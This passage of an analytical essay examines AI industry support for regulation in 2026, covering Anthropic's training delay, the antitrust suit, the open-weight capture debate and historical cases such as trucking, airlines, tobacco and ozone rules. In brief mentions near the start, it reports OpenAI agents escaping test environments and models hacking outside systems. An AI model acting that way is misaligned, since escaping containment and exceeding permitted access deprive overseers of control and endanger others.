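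| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models in September | An agent escaped from a closed test environment | "Real competitive cost," in OpenAI's words, with no figure | Launches of other products |
| OpenAI postpones its stock market listing | Altman said that it had too much safety work to do | Access to public investors in 2026 | Private fundraising |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some model launches. The pretraining delay is the best evidence of sincerity on the list, because Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had forced it. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence, because a company whose agent has just escaped would probably stop to find out why, whatever its leaders thought about regulation. On September 26, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing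 training for a second time after another escape.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. Lifland estimated that the delay will postpone dangerous AI by only a few days, since Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. The delay could therefore weaken Anthropic's competitive position considerably while doing little for safety.

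The pause might also have disrupted little of Anthropic's work. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover, somebody inside the company would probably expose it.

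Losing money on a delay doesn't prove that a company's motives are sincere, because a company that wanted a protective law might pay for credibility. Suppose such a law would be worth $2 billion to Anthropic, and a visible delay made Congress 5 percentage points more likely to pass it. A completely cynical company would then pay up to $100 million for the delay. At Anthropic's reported pace of $65 billion a year, six weeks bring in about $7.5 billion. Cynicism could explain the delay if it eventually costs the company 1 percent of that, or $75 million, but not if it costs 5 percent, or $375 million. Anthropic has not published a figure for the delay's cost.

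Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days but asks Congress to require 60 to 90. A company would behave this way if it wanted restraint but feared being the only one to exercise it. Amodei describes the same concern, so here his words are consistent with the company's conduct.

Both companies kept racing in other ways. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched AI products that act more independently while seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu. The New York Times reported during the launch that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. In listing documents that leaked at about the same time, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Its shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei's November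 essay.

OpenAI has also fired three safety employees, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni. Wang had coined the term "pacing," which was used in a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. They deny leaking to the press. This is their side of a dispute, but it concerns the kind of outside scrutiny that OpenAI says it wants.

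By early December, Sacks had not changed his mind. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also called Amodei's five principles "regulatory capture", arguing that small companies could not afford the costs. The companies had at least partly met the test he set in September, but that test meant little if he would accept no voluntary slowdown as evidence against capture.

### Karpf's objection

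Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Karpf argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise any part that hinders it. He concludes that the industry should not shape its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions are.

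His best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who worked in the same office for a fifth of the salary would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluator's pay matched Anthropic's, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

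Amodei named METR, a group that tests AI models, as a likely candidate, which makes this problem worse. Olson reports that sceptics point to a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Rival companies might refuse to admit METR because of those ties.

Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei asked for a government veto over releases, and in September he called on governments to make other companies accept embedded evaluators. By November he was asking for government power over training too. Karpf's argument works better as a rule about who should decide. A company with a financial interest can still give useful evidence about danger, just as a drug company can report side effects, but it shouldn't choose the tester, set the threshold or decide when the pause ends. Legislators could adopt all five of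 Amodei's principles without letting Anthropic make those decisions.

### Safety agreement or cartel

On September 18, six days after the endorsements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would have been under competition. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

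Under American antitrust law, Anthropic may delay a model for any reason it likes, but it may not arrange with OpenAI that both will delay. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the companies as accused of "publicly agreeing" to slow down. They could answer that three executives praised an essay and that none of them promised a date, a speed or a delay. But Altman's reply may be awkward for them, because Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions between competitors, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

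A safety pact and a cartel are hard to tell apart because both require competitors to agree to hold back and to have some way of detecting cheating. Two developers that agree to three more months of testing may prevent a disaster, but they also save three months of spending on competition while customers keep paying for the old models. Outsiders could check whether the companies restrict only dangerous work, whether they still compete on price, and whether an independent party can confirm that the extra time was spent on safety.

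A concern for safety may not be enough to justify limits on competition in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

A law would remove most of this risk. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves to do so. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Fear of such suits therefore gives a developer that wants to slow down another reason to support binding rules. It also gives the developer a reason to defend those rules later, since after a repeal it would have to choose between racing and risking a lawsuit.

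But the companies may not get a law or an exemption soon. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and asked why executives would want rules that could drive their own companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy." As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on any part of the case. In the meantime, the companies have good reason to slow down separately, and Amodei was careful to present Anthropic's delay as a decision it made alone.

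## The capture argument made by defenders of open models

When David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to slow down without a law, he drew on an argument that defenders of open-weight models had been making for three years. It has four steps:

1. People exaggerate the dangers of AI, or society can manage them with the laws it already has.
2. Safety duties assume that a developer controls every copy of its model.
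3. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control, so it can't carry out the duties.
4. The rules therefore hand the market to companies with closed models, which lobby for the rules because they know this.

If the last three steps are right, incumbents gain from AI rules and have a reason to defend them. Defenders of open models treat that gain as a reason to reject the rules. Someone who wants lasting limits on AI might welcome the gain, but their argument also depends on those three steps being right.

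### From licensing to a "DMV for AI"

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to approve a small cartel of AI companies and protect it from start-ups and open models. That October Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. At about the same time Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

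This was a reasonable suspicion in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft were asking for licences.

Vice President JD Vance took up the argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit. Harrison (2025) agreed in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* and described AI safety as a shield for the largest companies.

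In October 2025 Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." By then California had enacted SB 53, a disclosure law, so Sacks was using an argument against it that suited the licensing plans of 2023.

In July 2026 Sacks extended the argument to Chinese models. He objected to calling them "tainted" by intellectual property theft, which he considered unproven. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives his two examples of American companies that had built on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5: Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, and Cursor, which makes coding tools. Each had trained the model further on its own data. An American company can run such a model on its own machines without sending anything to China, so Sacks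 thought the label would cut American start-ups off from the models they build on for no good reason. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition." Such a label could protect an incumbent without imposing any compliance costs, because the incumbent's rivals would lose their supplier of models.

Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, compared Anthropic's proposals to a brand-name drug company designing the approval process for generic drugs. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Miller argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that businesses would end up renting their models from a company like Anthropic. The comparison also supports the other side, because strict approval and cheap competitors can exist together if legislators write a separate route for the competitors. American law has given generics a shortened approval route since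 1984, and they now fill about nine in ten prescriptions.

By August, Sacks was attacking the idea of any AI agency as "a DMV for AI," comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval while China adopted no such constraints. Sacks wrote that Amodei opposed distributing frontier AI because it was too powerful, and that he himself opposed centralising it for the same reason.

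### Sacks's fixed-cost objection

Sacks made his most specific objection on October 17, after Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. In a post on X, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ training operations still marked the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley."

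Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, hours after Amodei published his five principles. EconoTimes puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that the rules would therefore reach developers of much less capable systems. He called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially when a lab's product is a single model family. According to VandeHei and Allen, he added that the approach "does not work at all" for "the long tail of small custom models" spreading through businesses.

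The cost Sacks describes depends on the number of models, so his argument goes beyond the usual complaint about small budgets. Suppose an outside evaluation costs $500,000 per model. An incumbent that sells one model to everybody pays once, while a company with the same revenue that builds 40 custom models for 40 clients pays $20 million. If each client pays $300,000, the company loses money on every model.

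But the rule would have to cover those custom models in the first place. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A company that adapts an 8-billion-parameter model to a client's documents might use a billion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/200,000 of the threshold.

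The answer changes if a law also counts the training that the company inherited. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If that training counted, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover every custom version of the model, while the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ would cover almost none.

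Sacks's word "eventually" also matters because the cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations could fall. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to do that many. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. If the hourly price halved twice, it would cost $3.5 million.

Sacks has therefore found a real problem with any bill that relies only on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Legislators could fix it by raising the threshold, adding a revenue test, or making only the original developer pay for the evaluation. In September, Sacks called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on his Bloomberg interview. He disagrees with Amodei mainly over government approval of models.

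### Amodei's August reply

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei had reportedly predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Amodei answered the wider charge of capture in a post on X, which Kahn describes. He thought that Silicon Valley libertarians were too quick to see any regulation as capture, while people elsewhere were too quick to see it as a check on corporate power. He wrote that the effect depends on what the regulation contains.

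Amodei said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs, or applied only to the most advanced models. He also wanted to "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He thought open models only partly solve the problem of concentrated economic power, because somebody still has to pay for the computing to train and run them.

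The three state laws support what he said about exemptions. The computing threshold in Amodei's June essay fits that claim less well, because the essay doesn't pair it with a revenue test. A threshold of 10²⁵ in the October draft would also be hard to reconcile with his August post, unless the bill exempted small companies in some other way.

Exempting small companies doesn't exempt all open models. A start-up that publishes its weights escapes the heavier duties, but Meta or Alibaba would not, because their revenue is far too high. If large companies stopped publishing weights, start-ups that build on their models would lose out even though the law never applied to those start-ups. The EU AI Act comes closer to protecting openness itself, since it exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

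### Whether the dangers are real

Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). But the companies did not invent this fear. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. When Ng blamed large companies for the talk of extinction, Hinton replied that his departure didn't fit the theory. Hinton and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, both supported SB 1047, while Google and OpenAI opposed it.

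Support from independent experts is good evidence that people can want AI rules without profiting from them. It is weaker evidence that the rules are necessary, because these experts can be wrong, and LeCun, who knows the field as well as they do, thinks they are wrong.

The claim that the dangers are manageable had official support in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. The agency looked at marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. But a finding about the models of 2024 can't establish whether the dangers of later ones are manageable. Anthropic could limit who used Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted Amodei's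 June proposal, but nobody could limit who used a downloadable model of equal ability.

Downloadable models also carry their own risk, because users can remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A small model may therefore deserve attention even if its developer has little money, which is a problem for laws that exempt developers with low revenue.

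### Duties that need control of every copy

Publishing a model's weights makes some safety duties much harder to carry out and leaves others almost unchanged.

| Duty | Developer of a closed model | Developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Can comply | Can comply |
| Test the model before release | Can comply | Can comply, but should also test what users could do by retraining the model |
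| Protect the weights from theft | Must do so for as long as it keeps the model | Needs to do so only until release |
| Report serious incidents | Can look for misuse in its own records | Depends largely on other people to report misuse |
| Repair or withdraw a dangerous model | Can change or shut down the copies it runs | Can stop offering the model but can't reach copies that others hold |

The claim that open-weight developers can't comply therefore applies mostly to the last two duties. Legislators can also write those duties differently. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a model, but the version the legislature passed applied this only to copies under the developer's control.

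Such a clause makes compliance possible, but it doesn't make the model safer. Giving a product away shouldn't excuse its maker from dealing with dangerous faults. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the fact that its developer can't recall it is a reason to test it carefully before release.

Open release has benefits that a safety rule could remove. Outside researchers can examine the model, and customers get another supplier. The R Street Institute reports that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and credits competition, including from new entrants such as DeepSeek. The case for restricting an open release therefore depends on what the particular model can do, which a blanket rule for or against open weights would not take into account.

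### What the critics stand to gain

Critics of Anthropic often treat its financial interest as evidence against its arguments. Many of them have interests of their own.

Six months after Andreessen's essay, his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led a $415 million investment in Mistral, an open-weight developer. The firm also owned shares in OpenAI, so it could profit whether open or closed models won. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. Andreessen is one of the best-known people to accuse closed developers of capture, yet his firm was funding the same campaign as OpenAI's president. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that closed developers in general want strict regulation.

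Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. In November 2025 the New York Times counted more than 400 of his investments in companies with ties to AI. He rejected the article's suggestion that he was using his office for personal gain, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun was working for Meta when he accused its competitors. Harrison, who believes a company's incentives explain its view of AI safety, is a partner at the venture firm Contrary.

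Chip sellers gain when more companies train and run models, and a slowdown could reduce their sales. On the day of Sacks's Bloomberg interview, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a call from Trump on stage and played down the risks of AI, as 凤凰网 also reported. Nvidia sells to developers of both closed and open models, so it benefits from more AI of either kind.

None of this refutes the critics. Sacks's investments don't weaken his point about the 10²⁵ threshold. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, but that doesn't weaken Amodei's evidence about danger either.

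### Meta's retreat from openness

For years Meta was the most important large American company supporting open models. From July 2023 it let businesses use Llama 2 for free, except those with more than 700 million monthly users. In a July 2024 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the path forward for AI and said that Meta, unlike closed developers, didn't make money by selling access to models. Harrison similarly explains Meta's plan to invest $60 billion in infrastructure in 2025 by saying that better models improve Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Free models also made it harder for Meta's competitors to charge for theirs.

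In a July 2025 letter about "superintelligence," Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, because the technology would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Meta has therefore moved from championing open weights to deciding model by model whether to release them.

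Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason, but by then Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had more to lose by releasing its best models openly. His safety and commercial motives are as hard to separate as Amodei's. Meta's change of course still shows that large companies are an unreliable source of open models, with or without safety laws.

### Harm, intent and justification

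The capture argument conflates three claims that can each be true without the others: that a rule harms open models, that closed developers intended the harm, and that the rule is unjustified.

To show harm, a researcher would need to find developers that delayed or cancelled open releases, or start-ups that switched to closed models, because of the rule. Comparing places with and without the rule would help. The companies' motives don't matter for this claim.

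Proving intent requires evidence of what the companies expected and why they chose particular provisions. Internal messages would be the best evidence, followed by drafts. In Anthropic's draft, the 10²⁵ threshold is probably the critics' strongest evidence, since a company whose models far exceed it could have proposed a higher one. But the EU already used the same figure, and other parts of the draft would be strange in a plan to suppress open models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

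Few open-weight releases would meet that test. Hashim complained that the draft could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now, and thought Anthropic's business interests had won. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, did not find this reassuring. Sacks and these critics could both be partly right, because a rule can cost small developers money and still be too weak to stop a dangerous model.

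Whether the rule is justified depends on the size of the danger, how much the rule reduces it, the rule's drawbacks and what else might work. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) assumes that Amodei is sincere and asks him to support a different law, which would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold believes this would slow AI down at real cost to Anthropic. The law would also make any dangerous model on the market impossible to recall, and could encourage companies to keep their best models for internal use.

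Sacks proposes holding companies liable for harm instead. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has also chosen strict product liability, with rules that start on December 9, 2026. Liability avoids the wait for approval, but it isn't obviously better for open models. An open-weight developer might be sued over a copy that a stranger had altered, and one large judgment could bankrupt a small company. Meta had raised a similar fear about SB 1047.

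There appears to be no documented case of a developer withholding an open-weight model because of an AI safety law, and Miller's op-ed includes none. The closest case is Meta's announcement in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. When the models appeared that September, their licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. But Axios reported that Meta's problem was with training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests, but no law required the delay, and it published the weights that August.

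The lack of cases is only weak evidence that safety laws are harmless. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and California's law is newer. A developer that decides not to train a model, or keeps one closed, may never explain why. The critics would have their first clear case if, after New York's law takes effect, a large developer published a model under a licence that excluded the state and gave the law as its reason.

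## What industry support did for the life of earlier regulations

No AI safety law is old enough to show whether companies will still defend it after ten years, but older regulations in other industries offer evidence on whether company support makes a restriction last. American truckers and airlines operated under federal limits on competition for about four decades, and most of them fought to keep those limits. The largest American cigarette maker lobbied for a law on cigarettes. The largest producer of the chemicals that thin the ozone layer eventually supported limits on them.

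### How support could keep a rule alive

The most obvious way companies can help a rule last is by lobbying against its repeal. Stigler argued that a few companies can win a rule because each has far more at stake than any customer, and the same reasoning explains how they could keep one. Blocking a repeal is also easier than passing one, because a repeal has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and usually the president, and defenders only have to stop it at one of these stages.

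Companies and individuals may also make investments that pay off only while the rule lasts. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and a driver pays $1 million for a licence that brings in $50,000 a year. That is a 5 percent return, no better than many other investments, because the profit from the limit went to whoever sold the licence. But repeal would wipe out the $1 million, so the driver will fight it. Some compliance costs don't give companies this reason to defend a rule. A power company that has installed expensive pollution equipment, for example, could switch it off after a repeal and save the running costs.

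A rule can create jobs for regulators, auditors and compliance staff, who would lose work if it ended. Patashnik and Zelizer observe in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that when a rule benefits everybody a little, the public rarely organises to defend it, but businesses that make money from it may. Illinois's compulsory AI audits could create a small group of such defenders.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, studied what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. He said in a Niskanen Center interview that he had found a reform tends to last if it builds a coalition with a stake in it, leads companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weakens its opponents. He thinks organised groups matter more in the long run than opinion polls at the time a law passes.

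The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left Congress's procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, so lobbyists returned and legislators opened new loopholes. Airline deregulation, by contrast, abolished the agency that had protected the old airlines. According to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), a review of Patashnik's book, deregulation's defenders were largely newcomers and airlines that had invested in new routes, while several companies that had gained from the old system went bankrupt.

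Patashnik's work therefore supports part of the premise. Companies with a stake in a rule can help it last, but they may not be the ones that endorsed the bill. Early support can also vanish quickly. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, but repealed the law by large margins about a year later after an outcry over the cost.

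### Five cases

The table treats trucking and airlines separately, because their companies behaved differently at the end.

| Rule | Main industry supporters | What they gained | How long it lasted | What ended or changed it | Whether it bound conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking limits, 1935 | Trucking companies and the drivers' union | Few new competitors; high wages | 45 years | Regulators loosened it, then Congress did | Yes: routes, goods and prices |
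| Airline limits, 1938 | Established airlines | No new national competitors | 40 years | Regulators loosened it, then Congress ended it | Yes: routes and fares |
| Scrubber requirement, 1977 | Producers of high-sulphur coal | Customers who might have switched to cleaner coal | 13 years | Congress replaced it with tradable permits | New power plants only |
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | DuPont, later other producers | A market for costlier substitutes | Still in force | Governments tightened it | Yes: it ended nearly all production |
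| Tobacco act, 2009 | Philip Morris | Obstacles to rivals' advertising and new products | Still in force | Courts and regulators narrowed parts of it | Partly |
| New York taxi limits, 1937 | Owners of taxi licences | Scarce, valuable licences | Still in force | App-based services went around it | Yellow taxis, but not their new rivals |

### Trucking and airlines

American trucking companies opposed federal regulation until the mid-1930s. According to the Cato Institute, they changed their minds after the Supreme Court struck down a law that had let them agree on limits to competition. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 put them under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated the railways. Existing companies could keep their business if they could document it, but new companies needed a certificate.

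The economist Thomas Gale Moore, a critic of the system, writes on Econlib that from 1940 to 1980 a newcomer could hardly ever get a certificate if an existing carrier objected. The rules bound existing companies too. If a company with the right to drive from Cleveland to Buffalo bought the right to drive from Buffalo to Pittsburgh, it had to send freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road was much shorter. By the 1970s such rights sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

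Airlines had a similar system from 1938, under what became the Civil Aeronautics Board. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2013) reports that mergers had reduced the 16 original national airlines to 11 by the late 1970s, although traffic had grown by about 15 percent a year. In 1965 the cheapest flight from Boston to Washington cost $24.65. A flight only 59 miles shorter within California, where the board did not control fares, cost $11.43.

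These fares did not make the airlines especially rich, because keeping out newcomers doesn't stop the remaining companies from competing away the profits. The airlines couldn't compete on price, so they added flights, and many seats were empty. The share of seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s, according to Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1989).

In the mid-1970s, trucking and airline regulation both still had powerful defenders. The American Trucking Associations and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought reform. So did most airlines, whose officials said reform would bankrupt three large carriers within months. According to FEE, a free-market foundation, the airlines' opposition first weakened in September 1976, when United said it did not fear deregulation, and a few other airlines followed by June 1977.

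Meanwhile, Presidents Ford and Carter were appointing reformers to both regulatory bodies. The aviation board began to approve discount fares in 1976, and the trucking regulators started to loosen their rules in 1978, both before Congress acted. Congress deregulated the airlines in October 1978 and most of trucking in July 1980. Moore thinks the trucking regulators pushed Congress to act, since they were going to free the industry whether or not it passed a law. Derthick and Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation*, find the same pattern in airlines, trucking and telephones, where commissions that people had expected to obstruct deregulation led it. *What caused airline deregulation* quotes them as writing that by the end of the 1970s "capture was nowhere in sight." Regulators could lead deregulation even if their staff wanted to keep their jobs, because presidents chose their leaders.

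The truckers' fears were justified. Between 1977 and 1982, inflation-adjusted rates for full truckloads fell by about 25 percent. By 1990 the number of licensed carriers had more than doubled, and operating rights were worth almost nothing. The effect on air fares is harder to judge, because inflation-adjusted average revenue per passenger-mile fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after 1978 and had fallen by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before.

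If industry support makes rules last, rules should end when the industry stops profiting from them. Sam Peltzman checked this in 1989, and the Brookings summary sets out his results. The railways fitted this prediction well. By the early 1970s regulation was costing them money, so they asked for deregulation and got it. Congress deregulated trucking, however, while regulation was raising union drivers' wages by more than 30 percent and the gain was still growing. Peltzman thought that the airlines' gains had disappeared by 1978, but the economists Roger Noll and Michael Levine argued that the gains were rising.

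In 1980 Congress deregulated the railways, which wanted it, and trucking, over the truckers' opposition. Because the truckers resisted, new carriers still needed certificates, and companies still had to file their prices with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress did not abolish until 1995.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco act

Philip Morris had fought all the way to the Supreme Court to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco. In February 2000, weeks before the Court ruled in the industry's favour, the company decided to seek FDA regulation, as *Thank You for Regulating* recounts.

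Philip Morris said it wanted more certainty. A lawyer for its parent, Altria, hoped that supporting the bill would strengthen its reputation as the most responsible cigarette maker. Its rivals thought it was protecting its lead. Investor's Business Daily put Philip Morris's share of the American market at about 51 percent and that of Reynolds American, its nearest competitor, at about 28 percent. The bill's limits on advertising and new products would make it harder for Reynolds to win over Marlboro smokers. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a Reynolds spokesman called the bill "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades."

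More than 1,000 public health, faith, education and children's organisations also supported the bill, according to the Congressional Record. This coalition fits Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" very closely. Even so, the bill took nine years to become law after Philip Morris changed its mind. The Senate passed a version in 2004 and the House passed one in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), but President Obama did not sign the final act until June 2009.

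The act let companies go on selling cigarettes that were on the market by February 15, 2007, while newer products needed the FDA's permission. Yandle had named lenient treatment of existing products as a sign of industry support. The companies also pay for the regulation through fees, which probably protects it from budget cuts because Congress would save taxpayers little by making them.

Reynolds and several other companies challenged the act in court in 2009 and lost most of the case. Philip Morris did not join them, but in 2015 it and its rivals sued the FDA over how the agency applied the act. They disputed when a changed label turns a cigarette into a new product, and won part of the case.

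The act banned most flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, and it barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Smoking among American adults fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 12 percent in 2022, but it had been falling since the 1960s, so the act's contribution is unclear.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

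In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont fought regulation for over a decade.

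DuPont's business suffered anyway. American consumers turned against aerosols, and the government banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans. European governments did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. American factories had too much capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat after inflation for more than ten years. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s. The company dropped the work in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs.

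British scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs, and few companies could afford to develop them. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes and also bind European producers. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 2000.

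DuPont's support had limits. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted ten. In 1987 it told Congress there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation," as Greenpeace's hostile case study *Du Pont* points out. This position suited its interests, because restrictions that applied only to Americans had already reduced its sales.

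Once the treaty existed, Falkner writes, the producers tested substitutes together and competed to sell them instead of obstructing the treaty. DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. These investments would have lost much of their value if governments had allowed cheap CFCs back. Governments tightened the treaty several times between 1990 and 1995, and it has since halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

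The companies did not support every further limit, and positions on these limits followed the companies' investments. DuPont had expanded production of transitional chemicals that did less damage to the ozone layer, and an American alliance of producers and users warned against phasing them out quickly. Britain's ICI had put more of its money into substitutes that did not damage the ozone layer, and European governments argued for faster limits on the transitional chemicals.

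### Scrubbers and eastern coal

Coal-fired power plants release sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. In the early 1970s a new plant could meet the federal limit by burning low-sulphur coal, much of it from the western states. That threatened eastern mines, whose coal contained more sulphur.

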